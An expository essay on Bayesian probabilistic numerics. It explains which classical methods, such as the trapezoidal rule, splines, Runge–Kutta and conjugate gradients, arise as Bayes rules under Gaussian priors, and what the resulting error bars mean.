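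A two-term version of Poincaré's prior shows how it differs from Brownian motion. Suppose that $f(t)=A_0+A_1t$, where both coefficients have variance 1, and that we observe only $f(1)=1$. The covariance of $f(t)$ and $f(1)$ is $1+t$ and the variance of $f(1)$ is 2, so the posterior mean is $(1+t)/2$. This one observation at the right end determines the estimate everywhere, including the estimate of 0.5 at the left end. Because the same coefficients define the function across its whole range, it does not split into independent pieces at the nodes, and Poincaré's prior does not lead to the trapezoidal rule.

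This work had little immediate effect. According to *Universal Scalable Robust Solvers from Computational Information Games* (2017), the connection between inference and numerical approximation seems to have gone unnoticed until several mathematicians took it up decades later, beginning with Al'bert Sul'din at Kazan State University in the Soviet Union. In papers from 1959 and 1960, Sul'din assumed that $x(t)-x(0)$ was a Brownian path and looked for the rule with the smallest mean squared error. He found by direct calculation that it was the trapezoidal rule.

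Such a calculation does not need conditional distributions. Consider a rule $\sum_j w_jx(t_j)$ with weights that add up to 1, so that the unknown starting level cancels out of the error. If the path changes by a small amount at the point $s$, the function is higher or lower by that amount everywhere afterwards. The change therefore enters the integral with weight $1-s$, the length that remains. It enters the rule with weight $W(s)$, the sum of the weights at the nodes from $s$ onwards. Changes at different points are independent, so the mean squared error is

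$$\int_0^1\big(1-s-W(s)\big)^2\,ds.$$

$W$ is constant between nodes, so we fit a staircase to the line $1-s$. The best height for each step is the height of the line at the middle of the interval. With nodes at 0, 1/2 and 1, the step heights are 3/4 and 1/4. The weight at the last node is the height of the last step, 1/4. The weight at the middle node is the drop between the steps, 1/2, and the weight at the first node is the remaining 1/4. These are the trapezoidal weights. The squared misfit on an interval of length $h$ is $\int_{-h/2}^{h/2}u^2\,du=h^3/12$, which matches the variance of the bridge.

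The staircase argument compares only rules that are weighted sums of the observed values. This restriction doesn't exclude the optimal rule, because the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior is also such a sum after adjusting for the prior mean.

Sul'din may not have thought of this as statistical inference. He wrote about the links with regression and conditional probability in 1963, but Oates and Sullivan point out that the mathematics can also be read as linear algebra with no probability in it. They see the novelty in his use of a statistical criterion to derive the method itself. Earlier work had used statistics to study how existing methods perform, for example by treating rounding errors as random. Sul'din's result was a single estimate with a known average error. Mike Larkin later took the whole normal distribution, with variance $\frac1{12}\sum h_i^3$, as the output.

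### Diaconis and the meaning of knowing a function

The statistician Persi Diaconis gave the example its explicitly Bayesian form in *Bayesian Numerical Analysis* (1988), and O'Hagan credits him with tracing the approach back to Poincaré. As Cockayne and colleagues recount, Diaconis considers the integral from 0 to 1 of

$$f(t)=\exp\left\{\cosh\left(\frac{t+t^2+\cos t}{3+\sin t^3}\right)\right\}$$

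and asks, "What does it mean to 'know' a function?" The formula specifies $f$ completely. From it we can tell that $f$ is smooth, positive and below 20 on the interval. We cannot easily tell whether it is monotone, has a single peak or is convex, and the formula does not make the integral obvious either. Diaconis used the example to justify a prior that encodes the features the analyst does know, such as smoothness.

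*Unreasonable effectiveness of Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2019) extends the question to the error of a numerical estimate. The error also has an exact mathematical expression, so it is unclear in what sense it is unknown. As with the function, the Bayesian reply is that nobody has computed it yet.

Owhadi sets out Diaconis's method in four steps: put a prior on the continuous functions, evaluate the integrand at $n$ points, compute the posterior, and estimate the integral by the Bayes rule. With a Brownian prior, the last step gives the trapezoidal rule, which Diaconis treated as one case of a wider question about classical methods. The method is still in use, and *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025) lists the same steps and cites the trapezoidal rule as a classical method that a Gaussian prior can recover.

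Diaconis's own integrand has values of about 2.875, 3.123 and 3.410 at 0, 1/2 and 1, so the trapezoidal estimate is 3.1327. The true integral is about 3.1272, so the estimate is too high by 0.0055. The posterior standard deviation is again 0.144, about 26 times the actual error. The prior poorly matches what Diaconis says we know about this function. Brownian paths are continuous but have no slope at any point, while the formula for $f$ shows that it is smooth.

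### A smoother prior

One way to build smoothness into the prior is to integrate a Brownian path and use the result as the random function:

$$x(t)=\int_0^tB(s)\,ds.$$

Now the slope of $x$ is a Brownian path, so $x$ itself has a continuous first derivative. For $s\le t$ the covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(x(s),x(t)\big)=\frac{s^2(3t-s)}{6}.$$

With $t$ fixed at a node, the covariance is a cubic in $s$ up to the node and a straight line beyond it. The two pieces agree at the node in value, slope and second derivative. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of these curves, one for each node, so it is a cubic spline. The Bayes rule for the integral is the area under this spline, which passes through the data.

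The intervals are no longer independent given the function values, because the value at a node does not determine the slope there, and that slope affects the function on both sides. If the slope at every node were also known, the intervals would be independent again. Without the slopes, changing one value alters the spline on every interval, and finding the weights requires solving a linear system.

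The examples above come out as follows under the two priors, both with $x(0)=0$.

| | Brownian motion | Integrated Brownian motion |
|---|---|---|
| Prior standard deviation of the integral | 0.577 | 0.224 |
| Estimate from $v=x(2/3)$ alone | $0.667v$ | $0.708v$ |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.192 | 0.021 |
| Posterior mean of $x(1)$ | $v$ | $1.75v$ |
| Estimate from the values 0, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.211 |
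| Posterior standard deviation | 0.144 | 0.012 |

Beyond the last node, the mean now continues in a straight line instead of staying flat. The best guess for a Brownian path after the last observation is that it stays where it is, which is why the mean was flat before. Here the slope is the Brownian path, so the mean keeps a constant slope.

For the three values, the estimates differ by only 0.011, but the standard deviation under the smoother prior is about twelve times smaller. Both columns use the same function values, so all of that extra confidence comes from the prior. Integrating a Brownian path that starts at zero makes both the value and the slope of $x$ zero at the left end. An analyst could easily overlook the zero slope, but part of the extra confidence depends on it. If the starting slope is instead almost completely unknown, the estimate from the same three values rises from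 0.211 to 0.225.

Owhadi notes that integrating the Brownian path $k$ times leads to splines made of polynomials of degree $2k+1$. The trapezoidal rule is the case $k=0$. For Diaconis's integrand, integrating once and leaving the starting value and slope free gives a cubic spline through the same three values. The area under this spline is 3.1303, so the error falls from 0.0055 to about 0.003.

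## Which classical methods are Bayes rules, and for which priors

Diaconis asked more broadly which classical methods are Bayes rules, and under which priors. Nearly every integration rule is one, although some of the priors are very odd. For differential equations and systems of linear equations, researchers have found only partial matches. Many priors lead to the same method, so knowing that a method is a Bayes rule does not tell a user how large its error is likely to be.

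### Splines as posterior means

Numerical analysts define an interpolating spline as the smoothest curve through the data, by a particular measure of smoothness. In 1970 George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba showed that such a curve is also a posterior mean under a Gaussian prior. The straight lines and cubic splines derived above are both examples.

To see why, divide the interval into short steps of length $\delta$. Under a Brownian prior, the changes in $x$ over these steps are independent normal variables with variance $\delta$, so the joint density of the values on the grid is proportional to

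$$\exp\left\{-\frac12\sum_j\frac{(x_{j+1}-x_j)^2}{\delta}\right\}.$$

For a smooth function, the sum is close to $\int x'(t)^2\,dt$, so the path through the data with the highest density has the smallest integral of squared slope. A normal distribution peaks at its mean, so this path is also the posterior mean. The integral is smallest when the slope is constant between neighboring nodes, so the path consists of the chords used in the trapezoidal rule.

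If the prior is a Brownian path integrated $k$ times, the posterior mean minimises the integral of the squared derivative of order $k+1$ among functions that fit the data. For $k=1$, this integral is $\int x''(t)^2\,dt$ and the posterior mean is a cubic spline. Every covariance function determines a norm, and the posterior mean is the function of smallest norm that fits the data. The functions with finite norm make up the covariance function's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Brownian paths are so rough that their norm is infinite, so they don't belong to the space determined by their own covariance function.

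With noisy data the curve no longer has to pass through the points. If the noise has variance $\omega^2$ and the prior's covariance has scale $\sigma^2$, the posterior mean minimises

$$\sum_i\big(y_i-x(t_i)\big)^2+\frac{\omega^2}{\sigma^2}\int x^{(k+1)}(t)^2\,dt.$$

This curve is a smoothing spline, and the ratio $\omega^2/\sigma^2$ sets the trade-off between fit to the data and smoothness. Weinert and Kailath (1974), in *Stochastic Interpretations and Recursive Algorithms for Spline Functions*, used the statistical interpretation to derive algorithms that update a spline one data point at a time, which suits data that arrive in real time.

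### Rules that are exact for simple functions

For many classical integration rules, the analyst instead picks some simple functions and chooses the weights so that the rule integrates all of them exactly. Simpson's rule, for example, is exact for every quadratic.

Karvonen, Oates and Särkkä (2018), in *A Bayes-Sard Cubature Method*, build this idea into the prior. (Cubature is numerical integration, usually over several variables, and Arthur Sard developed a similar method without probabilities.) Their random function has two parts,

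$$x(t)=\sum_{j=1}^q\gamma_j\,p_j(t)+g(t).$$

The functions $p_1,\dots,p_q$ span a space $V$ of simple functions, such as the quadratics, and $g$ is a Gaussian remainder with mean zero. The coefficients $\gamma_j$ are normal with variance $\tau^2$, and in the limit $\tau^2 \to \infty$ no value of a coefficient is more plausible than another.

The smallest example has one node. Let $V$ contain only the constants, let $g$ be a Brownian path that starts at zero, and suppose that the only evaluation is $v=x(1/2)$. The posterior mean and variance of the integral are

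$$\frac{\tau^2+3/8}{\tau^2+1/2}\,v\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1{12}-\frac{1}{64(\tau^2+1/2)}.$$

With $\tau=0$ the function starts at zero and the estimate is $0.75v$, as before. The estimate rises to $0.917v$ when $\tau=1$ and $0.999v$ when $\tau=10$. As $\tau\to\infty$ it approaches $v$, the midpoint rule, with a variance of 1/12.

For any number of nodes, the limiting weights $w_i$ solve a constrained problem: minimise the variance of the rule's error on the remainder,

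$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\int g(t)\,dt-\sum_i w_i\,g(t_i)\right),$$

subject to exactness on $V$. Sul'din's staircase calculation was a case of this, because requiring the weights to add up to 1 makes a rule exact for constants. Adding functions to $V$ adds constraints and leaves less for the remainder to decide.

The main theorem assumes that $V$ has dimension $n$, the number of nodes, and that the only function in $V$ that vanishes at every node is zero. Karvonen and colleagues call such nodes unisolvent. Any three distinct points on a line are unisolvent for quadratics, but six points on a circle are not unisolvent for quadratics in two variables, because the circle's equation vanishes at all six. Under these conditions, the posterior mean of the integral is the only weighted sum of the data that is exact on $V$, and the posterior variance is the variance displayed above.

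We can write $x=p+g$, with $p$ in $V$. The rule integrates $p$ exactly, so its error on $x$ equals its error on $g$. The values of $p$ at the $n$ nodes can be any $n$ numbers, and the flat prior weights them all equally, so the observed sums $p(t_i)+g(t_i)$ give no information about $g$. The posterior distribution of $g$ is therefore the same as its prior distribution.

A corollary covers any rule with $n$ nodes and non-zero weights, provided that the integral weights its domain with a positive density, as the ordinary integral from 0 to 1 does. The proof constructs $V$ to suit the rule. It surrounds each node with a separate region and defines a function that is 0 outside the region and 1 inside it, except at the node, where its value is the region's size divided by the node's weight. The rule multiplies this value by the weight and gets the region's size, which is the function's integral.

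Karvonen and colleagues concede that this construction is somewhat artificial. An analyst with such a prior would expect the function to jump exactly where the computer evaluates it. The prior is easier to accept when the weights are positive and sum to at most 1, because ordinary step functions are then enough. For example, the plain average of $x(0)$, $x(1/2)$ and $x(1)$ comes from a prior on functions that are constant on each third of the interval.

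Smaller choices of $V$ have practical value too. Karvonen and colleagues priced a bond by integrating over as many as 127 variables, a problem with a known exact answer. They tried several length-scales for the covariance function (the length-scale is the distance over which function values stay similar). When the length-scale was poorly chosen, adding a flat prior on linear functions reduced the error by two orders of magnitude.

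### Generalised Bayes rules

A flat distribution over a coefficient gives equal weight to all intervals of the same length. Its total weight is infinite, so it can't be rescaled into a probability distribution, and statisticians call it an improper prior. Conditioning on enough data can still produce a proper posterior, whose mean minimises the posterior expected squared error. A method that returns this mean for every data set is a generalised Bayes rule.

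A rule derived from an improper prior need not be average-case optimal, because there may be no finite average to minimise. In the example with one node, the posterior variance is 1/12 for every value of $v$. The Bayes risk averages this 1/12 over the distribution of $v$, which is now uniform over the whole line with infinite total weight, so the risk is infinite for every rule, including the midpoint rule. For any finite $\tau$ the average exists, but the midpoint rule does not minimise it. Its mean squared error of 1/12 exceeds the optimum by $1/(64(\tau^2+1/2))$, which shrinks as $\tau$ grows but never reaches zero.

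Karvonen and colleagues summarise their corollary as "any cubature rule is a Bayes decision rule for some prior" and present it as an instance of Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Roughly, that theorem gives conditions under which, for any decision rule, some Bayes rule or limit of Bayes rules performs at least as well on every problem. With the flat prior, "Bayes rule" in their summary must mean a generalised Bayes rule.

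A proper prior can also give Simpson's rule, if the analyst builds it around the nodes. Let $x$ be a random quadratic with normal coefficients, plus independent Brownian bridges on $[0, 1/2]$ and $[1/2, 1]$. The bridges vanish at the nodes, so the three function values determine the quadratic. The bridges also have mean zero, so the posterior mean of the integral is Simpson's rule. The rule is therefore average-case optimal under this prior, with a finite Bayes risk of 1/48. But the prior is hard to believe, because it makes the function depart from a quadratic everywhere except at the three points the analyst chose to evaluate.

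### Runge–Kutta methods

A Runge–Kutta method solves a differential equation $x'(t)=f(x(t),t)$ from a known initial value $x(0)=x_0$ in steps of length $h$. In each step it evaluates the slope $f$ at a few points and moves along a weighted combination of these slopes. The method has order $p$ if the error of a single step is at most a constant times $h^{p+1}$.

Schober, Duvenaud and Hennig (2014), in *Probabilistic ODE Solvers with Runge-Kutta Means*, matched the first three orders to integrated Brownian priors. For order one, the prior integrates a Brownian path once. Conditioning on $x_0$ and the initial slope $y_1=f(x_0,0)$ gives a posterior mean of $x_0+hy_1$ at time $h$, which is Euler's method. For order two, the prior integrates twice, and the time at which the random process began recedes into the infinite past, which makes the prior improper. With a second slope $y_2$ evaluated at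 time $\alpha h$, the posterior mean is

$$x_0+h\left(1-\frac1{2\alpha}\right)y_1+\frac{h}{2\alpha}\,y_2,$$

the general Runge–Kutta method of order two. Order three requires a third integration and the same improper limit. It also requires a correction, because one of the slopes generally has to come from a point that is not on the current posterior mean.

These matches have two weaknesses. The first is that the model conditions on estimated slopes as if they were exact. For $x'=x$ with $x(0)=1$, $h=0.5$ and $\alpha=1/2$, the method estimates $x(0.25)$ as 1.25 and so computes a slope of $y_2=1.25$, while the true slope at that time is 1.284. Schober and colleagues' model treats 1.25 as an exact observation of the true slope and arrives at 1.625 for $x(0.5)$, where the correct value is 1.649. Wang, Cockayne and Oates (2019), in *A Role for Symmetry in the Bayesian Solution of Differential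 Equations*, conclude that the method is not strictly Bayesian, because that would require data that are a function of the true solution. They make a similar objection to several other probabilistic solvers.

The other weakness is that the match holds only for the first step. A Runge–Kutta method starts its second step from its own estimate as if that were a known value. Schober and colleagues tried this but found that it gives no joint distribution over the whole solution. Continuing to condition on new slopes gives a joint distribution whose uncertainty grows over time, but its mean is no longer the Runge–Kutta answer. They left open how to extend the match beyond order three.

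Wang and colleagues asked whether an exactly Bayesian method for ordinary differential equations exists, and found one for a limited class. Their method uses an equation's symmetries to transform it into a form that allows exact conditioning. Later work has made progress on partial differential equations. *Probabilistic Numerical Method of Lines for Time-Dependent Partial Differential Equations* (2021) contains a proof that one common ingredient, estimating derivatives from function values on a grid, meets the strict definition, where the data are exact values of the unknown. *Bernstein–von Mises theorems for Bayesian probabilistic numerics* (2026) gives convergence rates for a class of Bayesian solvers for nonlinear equations, and conditions under which the posterior becomes approximately normal. These results concern new solvers and do not supply priors for the remaining Runge–Kutta methods.

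### Conjugate gradients

The conjugate gradient method solves a large linear system $Ax=b$, where the matrix $A$ is symmetric and positive-definite, by moving an estimate of the vector $x$ along one search direction at a time. Cockayne, Oates and colleagues (2018), in *A Bayesian Conjugate-Gradient Method*, treat each direction $s$ as an experiment that reveals the number $s^\top Ax=s^\top b$. They prove that if the prior for $x$ is normal with mean zero and covariance $A^{-1}$, the posterior mean after each step is the conjugate gradient estimate.

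A system with two unknowns shows how the prior matters. Let $A$ be diagonal with entries 1 and 4, and let $b=(1,1)$, so the solution is $(1,\,0.25)$. The first search direction is $b$, and the information is the single number $b^\top b=2$.

| Prior covariance | Posterior mean after one step |
|---|---|
| $A^{-1}$ | $(0.40,\;0.40)$, the conjugate gradient estimate |
| Identity matrix | $(0.12,\;0.47)$ |
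| $(A^\top A)^{-1}$ | $(1.00,\;0.25)$, the exact solution |

Anyone who could write down the covariance in the last row could already solve the system. The same is true of the covariance $A^{-1}$. It cancels out of the formula for the mean, so the ordinary method works without it, but it remains in the formula for the posterior variance.

The conditioning also leaves out how the method chose its directions. The first direction uses all of $b$, and later ones depend on it too, but the posterior treats them as if someone had fixed them in advance. Sullivan (2019), in *Comments on the article "A Bayesian conjugate gradient method"*, accordingly describes the procedure as "approximately Bayesian". (The effect on its error bars belongs with the evidence on calibration below.)

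Other researchers have looked for different priors that give the same estimates. *Probabilistic Interpretation of Linear Solvers* (2014) puts a Gaussian prior on the inverse matrix instead of the solution, and leaves the choice of covariance open. *Probabilistic Linear Solvers* (2018) shows that this approach can also reproduce conjugate gradients, given a particular prior and particular directions. *BayesCG As An Uncertainty Aware Version of CG* (2020) introduces a prior concentrated on the space that the conjugate gradient method searches, and an approximation that makes it practical. That space depends on $b$, so this prior already contains information about the system being solved.

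### One estimate, many error bars

Even a complete match leaves the uncertainty undetermined. Take a Gaussian prior with mean zero and exact data $y$, where both the data and the quantity of interest are linear in $x$. Let $K$ be the covariance matrix of the data, $c$ the vector of covariances between the data and $Q(x)$, and $r$ the prior variance of $Q(x)$. The conditioning formulas are

$$E[Q\mid y]=c^\top K^{-1}y,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(Q\mid y)=r-c^\top K^{-1}c.$$

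Now multiply the prior's covariance function by $\sigma^2$. This replaces $K$, $c$ and $r$ with $\sigma^2K$, $\sigma^2c$ and $\sigma^2r$. The posterior mean becomes

$$\sigma^2c^\top(\sigma^2K)^{-1}y=c^\top K^{-1}y,$$

which is the same as before. The posterior variance becomes

$$\sigma^2r-\sigma^2c^\top(\sigma^2K)^{-1}\sigma^2c=\sigma^2\big(r-c^\top K^{-1}c\big),$$

so it is $\sigma^2$ times as large. For the function values 0, 0.3 and 0.2, with a Brownian prior, the results are as follows.

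| $\sigma$ | Estimate | Standard deviation | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.014 | 0.172 to 0.228 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.144 | −0.083 to 0.483 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 1.443 | −2.63 to 3.03 |

The trapezoidal rule is the Bayes rule in every row, so an analyst who sees only the estimates cannot tell which prior produced them. Schober and colleagues note that they can likewise choose the scale in their solvers without losing the match to Runge–Kutta. The argument requires exact data. In the smoothing spline above, the estimate depends on $\omega^2/\sigma^2$, so changing $\sigma^2$ alone would change the curve.

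Choosing $\sigma$ is like choosing a bound on the norm of the functions in worst-case analysis. Karvonen and colleagues recall that, for a Gaussian prior without the flat part, the posterior standard deviation equals the rule's largest error on functions whose norm is at most 1. For the trapezoidal rule with these nodes, the error is at most 0.144 if $\int x'(t)^2\,dt\le1$, and at most 1.443 if the norm can be as large as 10. The best rule is the same whatever bound is chosen for the norm.

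In the Bayes–Sard case, the rule leaves more than the prior's scale undetermined. When $V$ has as many dimensions as there are nodes, exactness on $V$ fixes the weights, so the remainder's covariance function affects only the variance. For Simpson's rule, with a flat prior on quadratics and the same three function values, different covariance functions for the remainder give these results.

| Remainder $g$ | Estimate | Standard deviation |
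|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0 |
| Brownian motion | 0.233 | 0.167 |
| Brownian motion integrated once | 0.233 | 0.015 |
| Brownian motion integrated twice | 0.233 | 0.002 |

The largest of the three non-zero standard deviations is more than 80 times the smallest, although all the remainders have $\sigma=1$. Under the first row's assumption, the function is exactly quadratic, so three values leave no uncertainty.

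The data cannot show how large the remainder is here either, because some quadratic passes exactly through any three points and the fit leaves no residual to judge from. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the usual improper prior on the scale then fails to give a well-defined posterior. They instead estimate the scale as if the flat part of the prior were absent, a procedure they call "admittedly somewhat unsound". In their test on three integrals, using a classical family of rules with 3 to 511 nodes, the 95% intervals always contained the true value. But this result depended on the scale estimate, because the rules themselves are compatible with intervals of any width.

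Knowing that Simpson's rule is a Bayes rule is therefore not enough to give an error bar. A user who wants one must also specify the remainder and its scale, and have some reason to think that they describe the function being integrated.

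## What the averaging distribution means

For the function values 0, 0.3 and 0.2, the Brownian prior gives the integral a standard deviation of 0.144. How far a user should trust that number depends on what the prior $\pi$ stands for. It might describe the population of problems the method will be used on, or one person's beliefs about one fixed function. The analyst might also have chosen it because it is safe or convenient. The proof that the best method on average is a Bayes rule uses only the mathematics of $\pi$, so the same method is optimal under all three interpretations, but the standard deviation means something different under each.

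In the earlier example with four possible functions, an observed value of 0 meant that the integral was 0 with probability 0.8, and the best answer, 0.2, had an expected squared error of 0.16. Suppose a program has integrated 1,000 functions in the proportions given by the prior. The observed value was 0 in 500 of these jobs, and the integral was 0 in 400 of those and 1 in the other 100. Averaging the squared error of the answer 0.2 over those 500 jobs also gives 0.16.

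An analyst with only one function to integrate has no collection of functions to count over, so 0.8 is a degree of belief. It means the analyst would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the integral is 0. The 0.16 is the squared error the analyst expects, and learning the one true integral will neither confirm nor refute it.

If the analyst chose the weights only because they made the algebra easy, 0.16 is neither a frequency nor a degree of belief. A user would need a separate argument to infer anything about the error from it.

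The population reading is the most concrete, and Oates and colleagues use it to motivate average-case analysis. But choosing the population is difficult because an integrand belongs to more than one. Diaconis's integrand is a smooth function, a positive function and an example from a statistics paper, and a method's average error may differ between these groups. The user also knows more about the integrand than which group it belongs to, and some of that knowledge may bear on the error.

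### The objection that the function is not random

A common objection to putting a distribution on $x$ is that $x$ is not random. A computer that evaluates the same function twice at the same point gets the same value. *Gaussian Measures Conditioned on Nonlinear Observations* (2024) calls it "counter-intuitive" to model a perfectly known function as a sample from a random process.

Cockayne and colleagues reply that the distribution represents a person's incomplete knowledge of a fixed $x$, not a claim that $x$ is random. Ordinary Bayesian statistics uses distributions in the same way for fixed unknown parameters, such as the mass of a planet.

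The objection is right about repetition. If we run the trapezoidal rule on one function a thousand times, we get the same error every time, so "95% probability" cannot be a frequency over repeated runs. But this does not rule out probability altogether. Arithmetic fixes the trillionth decimal digit of $\sqrt2$, yet someone who has not computed it can sensibly give each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth.

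This reply conflicts with the usual axioms of probability, which require certainty about the logical consequences of whatever one is certain of. The integral of Diaconis's function follows from its formula, so a perfectly consistent reasoner who knew the formula would have no uncertainty about the integral. The reply therefore needs a reasoner who remains uncertain about some consequences of the formula until a computer has worked them out. Briol, Oates and colleagues (2015) take this view in *Probabilistic Integration*. It is natural for the functions they have in mind, which have no convenient formula, but less natural when the formula fits on one line.

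The distribution also has to match what the person believes. The Brownian prior gives probability one to functions that have no slope at any point. Anyone who held that belief about Diaconis's integrand would bet any sum against a dollar that the function has no slope, even after reading a formula that shows it has a slope everywhere. Nobody would make that bet, so 0.144 is not anyone's uncertainty about that integral. Cockayne and colleagues say that Gaussian priors are popular because they are tractable, which is a reason to use them but not evidence that anyone believes them.

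The reply thus shows that a person may have a probability distribution for a fixed function, but whether a particular $\pi$ is that distribution has to be settled for each problem.

### Priors chosen for safety

Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, offered a way to use a prior without believing it. He treated a decision as a game in which the analyst chooses a method and an adversary chooses a distribution for the unknown to maximise the analyst's expected loss. The distribution with the highest Bayes risk is called the least favourable prior.

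In the example with four functions, the observed value leaves one flat function and one cupped function possible. If the adversary gives the cupped function conditional probability $q$, the best answer has expected squared error $q(1-q)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $q=1/2$. The best answers at $q=1/2$ are 0.5 and 1.5, the same ones that minimised the worst-case error. They give a squared error of 0.25 for each of the four functions, so the adversary cannot increase the expected error by changing the weights.

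On this reading, the probability of 1/2 is the weight that leads the analyst to the method with the best guarantee, not a frequency or a belief. The Bayes risk of 0.25 is the guaranteed squared error.

Kadane and Wasilkowski applied the same idea to a problem in which the analyst knows only part of $\pi$. The analyst must reconstruct a vector or function $x$ from $n$ measurements, each an inner product $\langle x,z_i\rangle$ with a direction $z_i$ that the analyst chooses. Assume that $x$ has mean zero and that the analyst knows only its covariance $V$. The aim is to find the measurements and the method that minimise the largest average error over all distributions with covariance $V$.

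For any choice of measurements, the least favourable distribution is the Gaussian with covariance $V$. The mean squared error of a method that is linear in the data depends only on variances and covariances, so it is the same for every distribution in the class. If $x$ is Gaussian, the posterior mean is linear, so no method does better than the best linear one. Under any other distribution in the class, that linear method has the same error, and a nonlinear method may have a smaller one.

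Suppose, for example, that $x$ has two uncorrelated components with variances 4 and 1, and that we measure the component $x_1$. If $x$ is Gaussian, $x_1$ tells us nothing about $x_2$, and the mean squared error is 1. Now suppose instead that $x_1$ is normal and

$$x_2=\frac{x_1^2/4-1}{\sqrt2}.$$

The components still have variances 4 and 1 and are still uncorrelated, but $x_1$ now determines $x_2$ exactly. A nonlinear method has no error, while the linear method's mean squared error is still 1.

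The best measurements are along the eigenvectors of $V$ with the largest eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues in decreasing order are $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$, the mean squared error that remains after $n$ measurements is

$$\sum_{i>n}\lambda_i.$$

Kadane and Wasilkowski present this as an interpretation of factor analysis, although statisticians today would usually call the calculation principal component analysis. Measuring $x_1$ is best in the example because it removes the variance of 4 and leaves 1. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the eigenvalues for Brownian motion. The first three are 0.405, 0.045 and 0.016, and the full set sums to 0.5. One ideal measurement therefore reduces the mean squared error of the reconstructed function from 0.5 to 0.095, and a second reduces it to 0.050. Each of these measurements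 is an integral of $x$ multiplied by a sine wave, so no single function value can supply it.

The guarantee assumes that $V$ is correct and covers only the mean squared error, which does not determine how often large errors occur. With the same variance, an error can be two standard deviations in size a quarter of the time, compared with about 5% for a normal distribution. The Gaussian is therefore the most cautious choice for squared error, but not for a credible interval.

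A Gaussian distribution also appears when the adversary chooses a function directly and the loss is the error relative to the function's size, measured in a norm that comes from an inner product. *Universal Scalable Robust Solvers from Computational Information Games* proves that the adversary's best strategy is a Gaussian field whose covariance comes from that norm. The analyst's best reply is the field's conditional mean given the data. The same field is least favourable whatever linear measurements the analyst makes. It is only a "weak" distribution, meaning that it gives probabilities for any finite set of measurements but need not be a genuine probability distribution on the space the adversary chooses from.

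### One number as a bound and as a standard deviation

In this last game, the analyst uses a Gaussian calculation to get a worst-case guarantee. The link between the two follows from Sul'din's calculation for the trapezoidal rule. There, a small change in $x$ at $s$ affected the error with weight $u(s)=1-s-W(s)$, where $W$ is the staircase built from the rule's weights, and the mean squared error was $\int_0^1u(s)^2\,ds$.

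Now let $x$ be one fixed function with a slope whose square has a finite integral. Adding up the same changes gives the exact error, $\int_0^1 x'(s)\,u(s)\,ds$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\left|\int_0^1 x'(s)\,u(s)\,ds\right|\le\left(\int_0^1x'(s)^2\,ds\right)^{1/2}\left(\int_0^1u(s)^2\,ds\right)^{1/2},$$

and the two sides are equal if $x'$ is a positive multiple of $u$. The largest error over all functions with $\int x'(t)^2\,dt\le1$ is therefore the square root of $\int u^2$, which is also the standard deviation under the Brownian prior. With nodes at 0, 1/2 and 1, both are 0.144. The function that causes this error consists of two parabolic arches, each 0.217 high, that touch zero at the nodes. The area under them is 0.144, but the trapezoidal rule returns 0.

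Mahsereci and Karvonen (2026), in *Bayesian Quadrature*, prove the general result for a prior with mean zero and covariance function $k$. The reproducing kernel Hilbert space of $k$ has an inner product that satisfies $\langle g,k(\cdot,t)\rangle=g(t)$, so taking the inner product with $k(\cdot,t)$ evaluates a function at $t$. Similarly, taking the inner product with

$$k_Q(t)=\int_0^1k(s,t)\,ds$$

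integrates the function. For a rule with weights $w_i$, the error on $g$ is therefore

$$\Big\langle g,\;k_Q-\sum_iw_i\,k(\cdot,t_i)\Big\rangle.$$

The unit ball is the set of functions whose norm is at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again, the largest error over the unit ball is the norm of the second function in the inner product. Expanding the square of that norm gives

$$\Big\|k_Q-\sum_iw_i\,k(\cdot,t_i)\Big\|^2=r-2w^\top c+w^\top Kw,$$

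where $r$, $c$ and $K$ are the variance and covariances from the earlier conditioning formulas. The right-hand side is also what we get by expanding the rule's mean squared error under the prior,

$$E\Big(Q(x)-\sum_iw_i\,x(t_i)\Big)^2.$$

The two expressions agree for every choice of weights, so the same weights, $w=K^{-1}c$, minimise both. The minimum is $r-c^\top K^{-1}c$, the posterior variance. Kanagawa and colleagues extend the identity to other linear quantities, such as derivatives. In each case, the quantity's root mean square under the prior equals its largest absolute value over the unit ball.

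The bound and the standard deviation still support different claims. The bound holds for every function with norm at most 1, but it does not show how often errors of any size occur. To use it, an analyst must know a limit on the norm. For Diaconis's integrand, $\int x'(t)^2\,dt$ is about 0.30, so the trapezoidal error with three nodes cannot exceed $0.144\times\sqrt{0.30}=0.079$. When 0.144 is instead a standard deviation, 32% of the functions drawn from the prior produce a larger error.

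Another difference is that the bound depends on the observed values, while the posterior standard deviation does not. Suppose we assume that $\int x'(t)^2\,dt\le1$ and observe the values 0, 0.3 and 0.2. The chords through these points contribute 0.2 to the integral. This leaves at most 0.8 for the function's departures from the chords, so the bound tightens to $0.144\times\sqrt{0.8}=0.129$. If the values were 0, 1 and 0 instead, the chords alone would contribute 4, and we would know that our assumption was false. The posterior standard deviation is 0.144 for both sets of data. Neither set contradicts the Brownian prior, which gives positive density to every pair of values at the last two nodes.

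### Functions with prior probability zero

Draws from the prior typically lie outside the space in which the worst-case bound holds. Mahsereci and Karvonen therefore warn against combining the two readings by drawing $x$ from the prior and applying the bound to it.

Brownian paths are too rough to have a finite norm. If we divide the interval into $N$ steps of length $1/N$, the approximation to $\int x'(t)^2\,dt$ is a sum of $N$ terms, each with mean 1, so the sum grows without limit as the steps get shorter.

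Similarly, when the prior's reproducing kernel Hilbert space has infinitely many dimensions, a draw from the prior lies outside it with probability one. A draw is a sum of independent random multiples of basis functions, and the sum of the first $m$ terms has an expected squared norm of $m$, which grows without bound. Kanagawa and colleagues point out that this is only an intuition, since the partial sums need not converge to the draw in that norm. The proof relies on Driscoll's 1973 theorem that, under mild conditions, draws from a Gaussian prior belong to a given reproducing kernel Hilbert space with probability either one or zero. The adversary's Gaussian field was therefore only a weak distribution, since its draws would not be functions that the adversary is allowed to choose.

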